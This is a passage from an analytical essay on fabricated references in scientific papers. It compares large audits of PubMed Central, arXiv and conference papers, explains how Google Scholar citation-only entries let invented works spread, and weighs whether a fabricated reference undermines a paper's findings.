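Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central received 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone. Topaz's team found about half as many, 4,046, in the same archive over more than three years. Both teams took their papers from the archive's open-access subset, and both counted a reference as fabricated only if they could not find its title in the large databases. The choice of papers and the definition can therefore explain little of the difference.

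The rates were rising, so a fair comparison uses figures from about the same time. For the last quarter of 2025, Topaz's team reported 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They had checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million papers, or about 39 per paper, so that rate equals 0.013 per cent of references. Zhao and colleagues put the rate in August 2025 at 0.27 per cent. Their sample has about 51 references per paper, so 10,000 papers would contain about 1,390 fabricated references.

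| Measure | Topaz's team | Zhao and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of references, second half of 2025 | 0.013% | 0.27% | 21 |
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers, second half of 2025 | 51 | 1,390 | 27 |
| Share of papers affected since chatbots came into use | 0.11% | About 2% | 18 |

The 2 per cent in the last row is the smallest increase in affected papers that Zhao and colleagues found in any of their four collections. *Nature* estimated that about 1.6 per cent of publications in 2025 were affected, based on an analysis that Naddaf and Quill describe in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*. That is closer to Zhao's figure and seven times the share that Topaz's team found for that year. However, *Nature*'s analysis covered all fields, and "invalid" may include more than non-existent works.

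### References without a PubMed number

Topaz's team checked only references with a PMID. This excluded about 28.5 million (23 per cent) of the 125.6 million references in the papers they audited, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, say that references needed a DOI or a PMID, but news reports of the audit consistently say they needed a PMID.

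A paper that does not exist has no PMID, though a reference to it may still carry one. Sometimes the language model makes up the number. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an early test by Alkaissi and McFarlane, in which ChatGPT gave five references on a medical topic. None of the titles existed, and the PMIDs belonged to unrelated papers. A reader who commented on Price's article suggested that wrong PMIDs can also come from matching software. Few journals ask authors for PMIDs, so publishers or the archive probably add most of them with software that looks for a similar record and sometimes attaches the wrong one. When the software finds nothing similar, a fabricated reference gets no PMID and drops out of the audit.

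This could account for the whole gap. Topaz's team left out about 115,000 references per 10,000 papers. If Zhao and colleagues are right, those 10,000 papers contain about 1,390 fabricated references, of which Topaz's team found 51. The other 1,340 or so would have to be among the 115,000 left out, so about 1.2 per cent of the references without a PMID would be fabricated. That is high but believable, since Zhao and colleagues estimate 1.91 per cent for SSRN. The rate among the academic references in that group would have to be somewhat higher, because many entries without a PMID are websites and reports. Looking up a few thousand of the excluded references by hand would test this, but neither team has reported doing so.

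The commenter also found a 2025 article outside PubMed, in a materials science journal, with at least nine references that looked invented. The DOIs for all nine did not resolve, and one reference was credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

### False alarms among 97 million references

Topaz's team also had a strong reason to be strict, because it was checking 97 million references. At that scale, an error rate of 0.01 per cent would produce roughly 9,700 false alarms. If the system also caught 4,046 non-existent references, fewer than three in ten of its flags would be correct. The same error rate would hardly matter in a check of 200 references.

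The team's system did much better than this. If 91 per cent of its flags were correct, as the hand check indicated, it wrongly flagged about one real reference in 267,000. Ella Flemyng, head of editorial policy and research integrity at Cochrane, told Price that the check covered 500 records and that the published account left out considerable detail about the methods.

The 2023 figures provide a check that does not depend on the team's reviewers. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that the rate stayed at about four flagged references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023. Even if all of those were false alarms, the system wrongly flagged only one reference in 98,000. At that error rate, fewer than 1,000 of the 4,046 flagged references would be false alarms. A constant error rate also could not explain the rise from four to 57 per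 10,000 papers.

Topaz's count is much lower than the other estimate. False alarms in Topaz's count can't explain the difference, because they would make the count too high. The filters that remove false alarms probably also discard some fabricated references.

### Is the higher estimate too high?

The excess rate would be too high if authors had simply started to cite more works that the databases lack. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, explain how they dealt with this. They fitted the equation

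U = α + ε + γ + η

to every reference. U is 1 if the reference is unmatched and 0 if it is matched, and α is a constant. The term γ is a separate allowance for each journal or other outlet that references name, so a shift towards poorly covered journals does not count as fabrication. The term ε, the excess rate, is the change in the chance of a failed match since November 2022, and η is the unexplained remainder.

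Some of the unmatched references in PubMed Central were to real non-English articles whose titles the citing authors had translated. The team therefore left out any reference to a journal that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. A change within a journal could still mislead the team, for instance if the databases had become slower to add its newest articles.

The best evidence for their estimate is a check by hand. Eight students searched the internet, without using language models, for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025. If the method works, the share they judge non-existent should equal

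p = ε / (ε + u)

where u is the unmatched share before chatbots. The students' results agreed with the predicted share within sampling error in all four collections, and the predictions were roughly 40 per cent or more. If only 0.013 per cent of PubMed Central's references had been fabricated, the students should have found no more than five non-existent works among the hundred from that archive.

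A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and a student may fail to find an obscure work that exists. Neither is large enough to produce a twentyfold error. The true rate in PubMed Central is therefore probably much closer to 0.27 per cent than to 0.013 per cent, and Topaz's figure is best read as a minimum.

### The survey that reported 17 per cent

An audit without a baseline or a hand check can go badly wrong. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter posted a preprint about 50 recent survey papers on language models. İlter reported that 17.0 per cent of their references could not be traced and took this "Phantom Rate" as evidence of widespread hallucination. Yet İlter's own breakdown attributed 78.5 per cent of the untraced references to faults in extracting the text.

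İlter later re-audited the same 50 papers and replaced the preprint with a version under a new title. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reports that none of the 939 references first classed as phantoms was fabricated.

The software had read the references from PDF files, which store the position of characters on a page but do not mark where a reference or an identifier ends. Its rule for recognising DOIs often included the text after the DOI, so lookups failed even when the printed DOI was correct. The software had also recovered no references from 16 of the 50 papers. İlter also found that nobody could reproduce the first version's figures for individual papers, and that it gave the study period as 16 months instead of four and a half.

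For the second audit, İlter took the references from the authors' original manuscript files and checked them against four sources. A failed lookup no longer counted as evidence that a work did not exist. İlter searched again for doubtful references, comparing authors as well as titles, and judged them by hand. Of the 9,012 references that could be checked, 13 were fabricated. That rate, 0.14 per cent, is less than a hundredth of the original rate.

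İlter gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25 per cent. The interval is probably too narrow, because 11 of the 13 came from two papers, and a different sample of 50 papers could easily have included none or several like them. The result is still of the same order of magnitude as the 0.39 per cent that Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv.

Extraction faults of this kind matter much less in PubMed Central, because the archive supplies structured reference lists. In Zhao and colleagues' sample, 92.4 per cent of the references already had separate fields for title, authors and year.

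İlter's second audit also found a type of fabrication that software tends to miss. Nine of the 13 references combined the subject of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and two of these had the real work's correct arXiv identifier. An automated comparison of authors caught only two of the nine. Naddaf and Quill describe a similar case. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned from Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognise the reference, whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

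Whether an audit counts such a reference depends on how closely the title has to match a database record. Zhao and colleagues accepted titles that differed by up to three characters, and allowed larger differences in long titles. They did not compare authors.

Checking author lists as well as titles can change the result considerably. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counted both non-existent works and references with a substantially wrong author list. It found at least two such references in about 5 per cent of 2025 papers at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security. *GhostCite*, which mainly searched for titles, found at least one invalid reference in 1.61 per cent of that year's papers at eight conferences in the same fields. Some difference was to be expected, because language models often give a real paper the wrong co-authors. But *Phantom References*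 describes its cases only as "likely" hallucinated, and false alarms may explain part of the difference.

### What caused the increase

The increase followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and appeared in all four of Zhao and colleagues' collections, which points to language models as a cause. But much else changed in scholarly publishing during those years, and Topaz told 林 that the timing was suggestive but that no single cause explained the rise.

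The link with AI-style writing is more specific. Zhao and colleagues had a commercial detector, Pangram, score 127,182 abstracts from arXiv. After subtracting each subfield's average score from before ChatGPT, they found the correlation of 0.44 with excess rates. Because such detectors make mistakes, they repeated the analysis with an open method that treats a collection of abstracts as a mixture:

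(1 − α)P + αQ

P is the frequency of each word in abstracts written by people, and Q is its frequency in abstracts rewritten by a language model. The method finds the value of α, the share of model-written text, that makes the observed words most likely. With this measure, the correlation was 0.36. Two quite different detectors therefore gave similar results, although estimated use explains only 13 to 19 per cent of the variation between subfields.

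The style of an abstract does not show how the author found the references. Researchers who write in a second language may use a chatbot to correct their English and may also cite more local works that the databases lack. Papers with AI-style abstracts could then have more unmatched references even if none were fabricated. This would not explain the rise in the unmatched share unless these researchers also became more common or changed what they cited.

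Changes in indexing are a weaker explanation. PubMed Central has begun to include preprints, but Zhao and colleagues removed them from their sample. SSRN has received many papers from outside the social sciences, but the increase remained when Zhao's team excluded those. Topaz's team did not rule out such changes in their own figures.

Paper mills are a more serious possibility. Topaz told Price that the fabricated references were concentrated among large open-access journals and publishers, where others have found mills to be most active. One publisher had more than 14 times the rate of the most selective journals in the audit. But mills do not easily explain why the rate also rose on arXiv and bioRxiv, because a preprint is worth much less to their customers than a journal article. Mills may well use language models too, in which case both explanations apply to the same paper.

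A few references contain strong evidence that AI fabricated them. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, found a paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 that credits an article about a web-browsing system to "John Doe and Jane Smith". The entry's arXiv number also looks like a placeholder. The reader who commented on Price's article searched for references that listed both a J. Doe and a J. Smith as authors, and reported more than 300 suspicious articles. Authors forgetting to replace temporary names could explain a few of these entries, but probably not hundreds of articles within a few years.

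The combined evidence makes it very likely that language models produced most of the additional non-existent references. Badalova and Mayr point out, however, that neither large audit establishes where any individual reference came from.

### Old and new errors side by side

Misquotation remains far more common than fabrication. The papers in Topaz's audit have about 51 references each. The meta-analysis by Baethge and Jergas found an average of 1.56 quotations per reference, so at that rate such a paper makes about 80 claims that it attributes to other works. On their estimates, about 13 of these would be wrong, six of them seriously. There would be an average of one fabricated reference per seven papers by Zhao and colleagues' estimate, or one per 195 papers by Topaz's.

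| Error | Before chatbots | Latest figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail in a reference | 38% in the median survey | – | References |
| Any quotation error | 16.9% | – | Quotations |
| Major quotation error | 8.0% | – | Quotations |
| Non-existent reference, Topaz's team | About 0.001% (2023) | 0.013% (late 2025) | References with a PMID |
| Non-existent reference, Zhao and colleagues | Subtracted as baseline | 0.27% (August 2025) | Academic references with a title |

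The 16.9 per cent for misquotation and the 0.27 per cent for fabricated references measure different things, so dividing one by the other does not show that misquotation is 63 times as common. The first is a share of quotations and the second a share of references, and a fabricated reference may be cited for several claims. Specialists found the quotation errors by reading the sources and sometimes disagreed about minor ones, whereas the fabricated references come from a search for titles. The 16.9 per cent is an average over four decades, while the 0.27 per cent is the increase above a baseline in a single month.

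The categories also overlap. A claim that cites a non-existent paper has no support, so it is in effect a quotation error, but earlier researchers often removed untraceable references before they counted. According to CIDRAP, Topaz's team compared the new problem with an old finding that about one in four references contains errors. That figure matches the 2015 estimate by Jergas and Baethge, which they have since recalculated as 17 per cent of quotations.

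The 2023 figure in the table helps estimate the rate before ChatGPT, which the hand checks did not settle. Many papers published early that year had been written before ChatGPT came out, and the rate stayed flat throughout the year. If the earlier rate was also four per 10,000 papers, non-existent works made up no more than about one in 98,000 references with a PMID. The share may have been higher among references without one.

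Baethge and Jergas found hardly any trend in quotation errors over forty years, whereas fabricated references in Topaz's audit rose almost thirteenfold between 2023 and the end of 2025. Most of this growth came after mid-2024, when the rate doubled roughly every five months. The rate then grew by only 11 per cent between the last quarter of 2025 and the first seven weeks of 2026, so the rise may be slowing, although that is a short period. Zhao and colleagues' estimated rate for PubMed Central would have to double almost five more times to reach 8 per cent, the share of quotations that are seriously wrong.

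The meta-analysis covers articles only up to 2022, and no comparable survey shows whether chatbots have changed the rate of misquotation. An author who asks a chatbot for a supporting reference and receives a real paper may cite it without reading it, just as earlier authors copied references from one another. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Price that fabricated references were the "tip of the iceberg". He considers inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations from AI the larger problem and says nobody can yet detect them reliably.

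Fabricated references may help to locate those citations. A fabricated entry shows that the author did not check at least part of the list, whereas an author can misquote a real paper even after reading it carefully. Zhao and colleagues took papers with unmatched references and compared their real references with the reference lists of similar papers. The real references, like the fabricated ones, went to more productive and more frequently cited researchers than those in the comparison papers. This would be expected if a chatbot had also suggested some of the real papers, though less experienced authors might favour famous names without any help.

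## What happens to fabricated references after publication

Most of the fabricated references that authors submit get published, and later authors can then copy them. Zhao and colleagues measured how many get through arXiv's moderation and how many remain when journals publish papers that first appeared on bioRxiv.

### Moderation and peer review

arXiv's moderators use screening software to help them decide which manuscripts belong on the server, but they do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025 the excess rate in these manuscripts had reached 2.2 per cent, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The team estimated how many fabricated references each group contained and found that 78.8 per cent of the total were in accepted papers. The moderators had therefore kept about one in five off the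 server.

That is better than chance. The two figures are consistent if rejected manuscripts contain about 6 per cent of all submitted references. Moderators would then keep out 21 per cent of fabricated references but only 6 per cent of references in general. They probably do so without noticing the fabricated references, because manuscripts with invented sources tend to have other faults too. These data predate arXiv's current policy. According to Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, arXiv now imposes a one-year ban on anyone whose paper plainly contains unchecked AI output, such as invented references.

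To see how many fabricated references journals catch, Zhao and colleagues found the published versions, in PubMed Central, of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references. They estimate that 85.3 per cent of the fabricated references in the preprints remained in the journal versions. As elsewhere in their audit, they based the estimate on the excess rate and did not confirm each reference individually.

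The 85.3 per cent does not measure the chance that a fabricated reference gets past a journal, because the sample contains only preprints that a journal eventually published. It leaves out any that reviewers turned down, perhaps partly because of their references. Reviewers may not have caught all of the missing 14.7 per cent either, since authors often cut even real references when they revise a paper. Estimating how many the reviewers caught would require comparing how often fabricated and real references disappeared from the same preprints. The percentages for the two stages come from different servers with different authors, so multiplying them does not reliably show that two thirds of fabricated references survive both.

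The survey in *GhostCite* helps explain why so many fabricated references survive. Of the 30 respondents who answered as reviewers, 23 said they do not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a submission of containing fake references. Asked what they do about a suspicious reference, 44.4 per cent of respondents said they look into it privately or ignore it, so the editor never hears about it. The sample is small, and the respondents, who were volunteers, may have overstated how careful they are.

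Publishers rarely act later either. Price reports that publishers had done nothing about more than 98 per cent of the affected papers in the audit by Topaz's team, so others could still copy nearly all of those references.

### How a non-existent paper gets a search result

Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* how a work that nobody wrote can turn up in Google Scholar. Like other citation indexes, Google Scholar collects papers, extracts their references and tries to match each one to a work it already holds, then uses the matches to calculate citation counts. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to display only references that match. Google Scholar also creates records for works it cannot find, using the details printed in the citing papers, and labels them "[CITATION]". These citation-only entries have a citation count but no abstract and usually no link to the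 text.

Google Scholar probably does not create a record for every unmatched reference. Tay guesses that it creates one only after several papers have cited the same work.

Many citation-only entries stand for real works, such as books that exist only in print. Tay's blog posts have such entries because scholarly papers have cited them. A missing link is therefore weak evidence that a work is fabricated, which makes entries for fabricated works persuasive. Suppose a chatbot gives an author an invented title on the use of data in schools. She searches for it in Google Scholar, as librarians advise, and finds the title, two names she knows from the field and a count of 40 citations. The entry has no link, but many older works also lack one, so she cites the paper. Once Google Scholar indexes her article, the count rises to 41, and the next author has slightly more reason to believe the paper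 exists.

*When Citations Lead Nowhere*, by Han, Manoharan and colleagues, describes the same process. They examined more than 3,200 papers on AI in education and related subjects, published between 2023 and 2025, and found 69 with at least one reference that they could not verify. They were most surprised by how such references appeared in the search systems that researchers use every day, where the titles could be found only because other papers had cited them.

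Many authors copy their references from Google Scholar. In the *GhostCite* survey, 72.6 per cent of those who answered said they prepare references with the site's "Cite" button, which produces a finished entry to paste into a list. Of the 94 respondents, 39 admitted to pasting entries in BibTeX, a common format for reference data, without checking them.

Even experts can find a citation-only entry hard to judge. A 2024 security paper cites "Detail enhancement analysis based hardware Trojan detection using thermal maps", supposedly a 2018 journal article. The *GhostCite* researchers found it only in Google Scholar's citation records, which showed a consistent group of researchers citing it. The journal's archive has no such paper, and the volume and page numbers do not match its issues for that year. The *GhostCite* researchers suspect it may be an internal or restricted document that outsiders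 cannot obtain. If so, it is a real work with a misleading entry, and no language model was involved.

The entries can also spread beyond Google Scholar. Tay points out that some publishing platforms automatically link each reference to the reader's library. If the work does not exist, the link can still open what looks like a catalogue record, with a button to request a copy from another library.

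To measure how common these entries are becoming, Zhao and colleagues calculated the share of references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as references in other papers. This share has risen steeply since 2024 in all four of their collections, though they don't say by how much. Part of the rise would have happened without any copying, because Google Scholar creates more of these entries as more fabricated references are published. A manuscript that appears first as a preprint and then in a journal might also count as two citing papers.

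Citation-only entries can also cause the audit to miss fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues accept any title that several papers have cited, so a fabricated reference passes once enough authors have copied it. The made-up Van der Geer article, which has 1,180 citations in Google Scholar, would pass. Suppose models generate 1,000 fabricated references in one year, each in a different paper, and the audit counts them all. The next year they generate another 1,000, and authors also copy 100 of the old ones into five more papers each. The total has risen to 1,500, but the audit could miss all 500 copies and show no increase.

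### The article Ben Williamson did not write

The best-documented example of a non-existent article that has been cited repeatedly is "Education Governance and Datafication", supposedly by Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, and Nelli Piattoeva. They have published together on related subjects but did not write this article. Williamson traced its citations through Google Scholar and called it a "zombie citation", according to Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026) reports that he told *The Observer* how the article had taken on a life of its own.

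When Tay looked up the article, it had a citation-only entry with 43 citations. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tay thinks a person may have made the original mistake, perhaps by merging two real papers, but adds that the citing papers were of very poor quality and that their dates may be wrong.

The 43 citations may have arisen in several ways, not only by authors copying one another. Some authors may have taken the reference from an earlier paper's list and others from the Google Scholar entry. A chatbot with web search may have found it on a page that cites it. Models may also have invented slightly different versions, which Google Scholar then combined into one record.

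Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a preprint that followed up the case. Its author argues that such references are predictable recombinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. The study drew on 137 papers that the author could open and found duplication in nearly 30 per cent of cases, so most of the references apparently differed in some detail. The author also had a chatbot write ten essays on data in school governance. In these essays, 9.2 per cent of the references were invented, and one exactly matched the most common version of the Williamson article.

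The match suggests one way the same false reference could appear in two papers whose authors never saw each other's work. If Williamson and Piattoeva are the most likely names for the topic and "datafication" is the most likely word for the title, a model may produce the same combination repeatedly. The chatbot could also have found the reference online, so a single match does not show that it generated the reference independently.

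Other experiments suggest that exact repeats of invented references are possible but not usual. *GhostCite* repeated its requests for references and scored how consistently the same titles came back. The most consistent model averaged 0.58 for real papers, but no model averaged above 0.23 for invented ones.

### Invented authors with real identifiers

Models repeat invented names more readily than invented titles. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked models from three developers to make up scientists and other experts. When asked for a pair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 included both "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen" in 23 per cent of its answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in up to 93 per cent. The most common names differed by developer, and the Vasquez and Chen pair had almost disappeared from the Claude models of 2026.

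The researchers then looked for these names in scholarly databases. On Zenodo, an open repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, they searched for two nonexistent journals and found 1,655 records of papers attributed to them. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although the search had not used her name. The records gave publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but 99 per cent of the DOIs were registered in March and April 2026, according to the DOI registry's timestamps.

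Each of these papers has a file and a working DOI, so a reference to one would lead to a file, unlike a reference to the Williamson article. It would also pass checks that only test whether an identifier works. But Brzozowski and Chung found no sign that genuine papers had begun to cite the records, and Semantic Scholar had indexed none of them by May 2026. The invented names therefore recur because models keep producing them, and their recurrence is not evidence that authors copy fabricated references.

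The false dates matter to the Williamson case. If somebody can upload a paper in 2026 and date it 2021, the date printed on a citing paper is poor evidence that the reference is older than ChatGPT. The date an independent service first recorded the citing paper would be much better evidence.

### Copying before and after chatbots

*GhostCite* provides the best data on how often invalid references repeat within a fixed set of papers. The most repeated of its 739 invalid references, which appeared in 16 papers, gave the wrong title for AugMix, a real paper. The error may have come from OpenReview, a website that many conferences use for peer review, because its "cite" button supplies that title. *GhostCite* also traced a wrong entry from a prominent paper to later papers that had copied it, but that entry also referred to a real work. Both are bibliographic errors of the kind Simkin and Roychowdhury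 studied, except that a website seems to have supplied one of them.

The other invalid references hardly repeat at all. The ten most repeated titles account for 48 of the 739, and the tenth appeared in only two papers, so no title outside the ten can have appeared more than twice. The remaining 691 references must therefore contain at least 346 different titles and may contain as many as 691. The older errors look very different:

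| Error | Different versions | Appearances | Appearances per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misprints of the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper | 45 | 196 | 4.4 |
| The Van der Geer article, Google Scholar, 2020 | 1 | 1,180 | 1,180 |
| Invalid references in *GhostCite* | 356 to 701 | 739 | 1.1 to 2.1 |

So far, fabricated references seem to be mostly separate inventions, whereas the best-known older errors were single mistakes that hundreds of authors repeated. Researchers noticed those older errors because they were so common, so the comparison exaggerates the contrast. There may also have been many non-existent references before chatbots that appeared once and that nobody looked for.

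The *GhostCite* figures also exclude copies in papers outside its eight conferences. Google Scholar shows 220 citations of the wrong AugMix title, almost 14 times as many as the audit found. A fabricated reference that appears once in the audit could have a dozen copies elsewhere. The 739 include human errors from before 2023, so they are only a rough guide to what models fabricate.

Fabricated references have had little time to spread, because most have appeared since mid-2024 and an author who copies one today may not publish for another year. The Van der Geer article had circulated for much longer when Kroonenberg noticed it, and it began in templates that many authors used at once. It also reached prominent papers. Harzing and Kroonenberg found that 15 of the 20 most cited papers containing it were journal articles, although journal articles made up only 11 per cent of all papers citing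 it.

There are also reasons to expect fabricated references to be copied less than misprints. Thousands of authors wanted to cite Kosterlitz and Thouless, and a wrong page number did not stop them from finding the paper. An invented article usually first appears in one paper's reference list, where few people will see it, and anyone who tries to read it will find nothing. Citation-only entries weaken both limits on copying, because they make the title visible to people who have never seen the original list and make the missing text seem to have a harmless explanation.

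The evidence that fabricated references are invented separately rather than copied is therefore fairly good for computer science conferences up to 2025 and thin for everything else. Topaz's team identified each fabricated reference individually, so they could improve this evidence without a new audit by counting the different titles and checking whether each one appears more often, on average, from year to year. A rise would suggest copying, but models that generate the same fake reference repeatedly could also cause one.

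When the same fabricated reference appears in several papers, researchers would have to compare those papers to tell whether authors copied it or got it separately from a chatbot. An author who copied it from an earlier paper will often cite that paper too, or use several of its neighbouring references. Papers whose authors each got it from a chatbot may have nothing else in common. A shared misspelling or wrong page number is also stronger evidence of a common source than a shared title made of predictable words.

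If better chatbots invent fewer references, the number of fabricated references in new papers should fall after the usual publication delay, provided authors mostly take them directly from chatbots. If the number stays high and the same old titles keep appearing, authors are mostly copying them from earlier papers. Audits can detect this copying only if they stop treating repeated citation as proof that a work exists.

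## Consequences for the reliability of scientific knowledge

Scientists take most of what they know from other people's reports, which philosophers call testimony, because nobody can repeat every experiment. References make scientific testimony easier to check than most. In the *Lancet* letter reporting their audit, quoted by beSpacific, Topaz and his co-authors write that every reference implies that a source exists and supports the claim. An author who misquotes a real paper gets only the second part wrong, while a fabricated reference makes both parts false.

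### What a reader loses

Sometimes a fabricated reference leaves a true claim unsupported. Suppose a paper's introduction correctly states that type 2 diabetes has become more common, but cites a survey that a chatbot invented. The author could replace the reference with a real survey in a few minutes. Readers who believe the claim are correct, but the paper has given them no good reason to believe it.

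A fabricated reference can also make a false claim credible. Resnik and Hosseini imagine a systematic review of a drug's side effects. Such a review collects the studies on a question by a stated method, and this one reports that five out of 100 articles mention a particular reaction. But a language model made up all five, and none of the other 95 mentions the reaction. Until somebody notices, doctors might avoid the drug because of a reaction that nobody has observed.

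Chatbots also make it harder for authors to notice that a claim lacks evidence. An author who searches a database for evidence and finds none has a reason to doubt her claim. If she asks a chatbot instead, she will usually get a title that fits her claim, whether or not any evidence exists. Nobody knows how often the claims attached to fabricated references are false, because the large audits checked only whether the cited works existed.

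Readers who try to check a fabricated reference lose time. A real paper usually turns up within a minute, but someone looking for a non-existent one has to decide when to give up. Retraction Watch reports that the librarian Jessica Waite could not find two references in the article on bowel surgery, then looked for all 14 and found that 12 did not exist. The author supplied a new list, which contained more non-existent sources, and finally a third with real ones. A researcher who never checks may lose much more time by planning a study around a result that nobody obtained.

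Finally, fabricated references reduce trust in references generally. A commenter on *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, compared having to screen every paper for fake material to having to check every $10 bill for forgery. That much suspicion isn't justified yet. At the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central, a reader who follows up ten references a week would come across a fabricated one about every 37 weeks. But she can't tell in advance which reference will be fabricated, so even a low rate makes every reference slightly less useful.

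Some researchers have responded by distrusting particular authors and journals. A peer reviewer who commented on Price's article finds fabricated references almost weekly and keeps private lists of both. This harms honest authors less than general suspicion would, but an author who made one formatting mistake can end up on such a list without knowing it and has no way to appeal.

### Why one false reference may matter little

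GPTZero examined more than 4,000 papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference and found hallucinated references in at least 53. In January 2026 the conference's board replied that even if 1.1 per cent of papers had incorrect references because of language models, their content was "not necessarily invalidated" (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). It suggested that some authors might have given a model a partial description of a source and asked for a formatted entry.

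There is a good case that fabricated references need not invalidate a paper's findings. The validity of a mathematical proof does not depend on its reference list, and an experimental result depends on the data and the code. Resnik and Hosseini, who call some fabricated references misconduct, agree that most references are not needed to validate a paper's findings. Most affected papers contain only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz told Price that many of these were probably honest mistakes.

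A fabricated reference doesn't prove that the author had no real source. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain in July 2026. Its authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references and had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. If the authors' account is true, they started with identifiers for real papers, and the references went wrong only when Copilot formatted them. Jessica describes a friend who gave a model a complete and correct list just before a deadline and asked it to fix the formatting. The model added a non-existent paper and listed the friend as an author alongside well-known researchers.

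Misquotation is also a much larger problem, and journals have tolerated it for decades. By Baethge and Jergas's estimates, a typical biomedical paper contains about six claims that the real sources cited for them do not support. A fabricated reference, cited once or twice, adds one or two more. Retracting every paper with an unsupported claim would mean retracting most of the medical literature. Fabricated references are also easier to detect than misquotations, which is why one commenter on Jessica's post preferred hallucinated references to wrong ones.

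Better chatbots may not solve the larger problem of citations that don't fit the text. *Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which two OpenAI models wrote manuscripts about training health workers with simulations. The models got 60.4 per cent of the references right, but only 22.2 per cent of the citations in the text were highly relevant to what they were cited for.

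The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the false references were incidental. Hosseini complained to Price that Topaz's audit did not separate references that support a paper's conclusions from those that only supply background, and neither did the other large audits. A single fabricated reference may support a minor remark or a paper's central premise. The NeurIPS board said that working out the implications would take much more effort. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, told Goldman that about half of the affected papers were probably written by AI or with a lot of help from it. His company sells AI detectors, which make mistakes, but if he is roughly right, formatting accidents explain only some of the cases.

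### Why it may matter a great deal

Jessica thinks a conference should treat a hallucinated reference as it would treat invented experimental results, however sound the rest of the paper is. Machine learning researchers know that language models invent references. If they use one anyway and leave no time to check its output, she argues, they show that getting the facts right is not a priority. She objected to the NeurIPS board's statement because it would tempt other authors to take the same risk. She didn't much mind whether NeurIPS let the 2025 authors correct their papers.

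Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of leading American medical journals, wrote in a commentary on the *Lancet* audit that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. The organisers of the 2026 ACL conference acted on a similar principle. They rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted, after finding non-existent references in them and having people confirm each case. ACL said that a citation is a formal assertion about how two works are related, and that making one up compromises the whole document.

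One reason for such severity is that nobody can correct the claim by checking its source. A reader who discovers that the source does not exist still doesn't know whether the claim is true. This matters more in fields where results are difficult to reproduce. Tian points out that AI research is one of these fields, so readers there rely on references to trace a result to something they can test.

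The other reason is that a fabricated reference is evidence that the author was careless. Suppose that one author in ten never checks references and lets a fabricated one through in every tenth paper, while careful authors do so in one paper in a thousand. Out of 10,000 papers, the careless authors write 1,000, of which 100 contain a fabricated reference, and the careful ones write 9,000, of which nine do. Anyone who finds a fabricated reference can then be about 92 per cent sure that the author was careless. The proportions are invented, but they show how a reader can learn much more about an author from one false entry than its share of the reference list would suggest. arXiv applies this reasoning in the policy that Cohen and Yagel quote, under which clear evidence of unchecked AI output means that "we can't trust anything in the paper".

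The evidence doesn't fully support that sentence. A fabricated reference shows that nobody properly checked the final reference list. It doesn't show that the authors hadn't read the literature, as the commentary on the ageing brain illustrates, and it is even weaker evidence that they were careless with their data. The high rate of fabricated references in manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators gives some support to the wider inference, but nobody has tested whether the results of affected papers are wrong more often than those of similar papers.

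Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. The NeurIPS board asked whether a paper's result still holds, which depends on what the reference was cited for. Jessica and the two editors asked what authors will do next time, and the reference's role hardly affects that. A reader deciding whether to believe a particular finding needs an answer to the board's question, and has most reason to worry about review articles, because their references are their data.

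### From reviews to guidelines and policies

Doctors seldom read individual studies before treating a patient. Many follow clinical guidelines, which rely on systematic reviews. Topaz told 林 that fabricated references in reviews could therefore end up in the evidence used to make treatment decisions. He added that his team had not followed any patients and could not say whether anyone had been harmed.

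To include a study in a systematic review, researchers normally find it in a database, obtain the text and copy out its results. They can't do this with a paper that doesn't exist, unless they have handed the work to a chatbot. Resnik and Hosseini accept that a responsible reviewer is therefore unlikely to include such a paper. Less formal reviews, which summarise a subject without a fixed search method, lack this protection.

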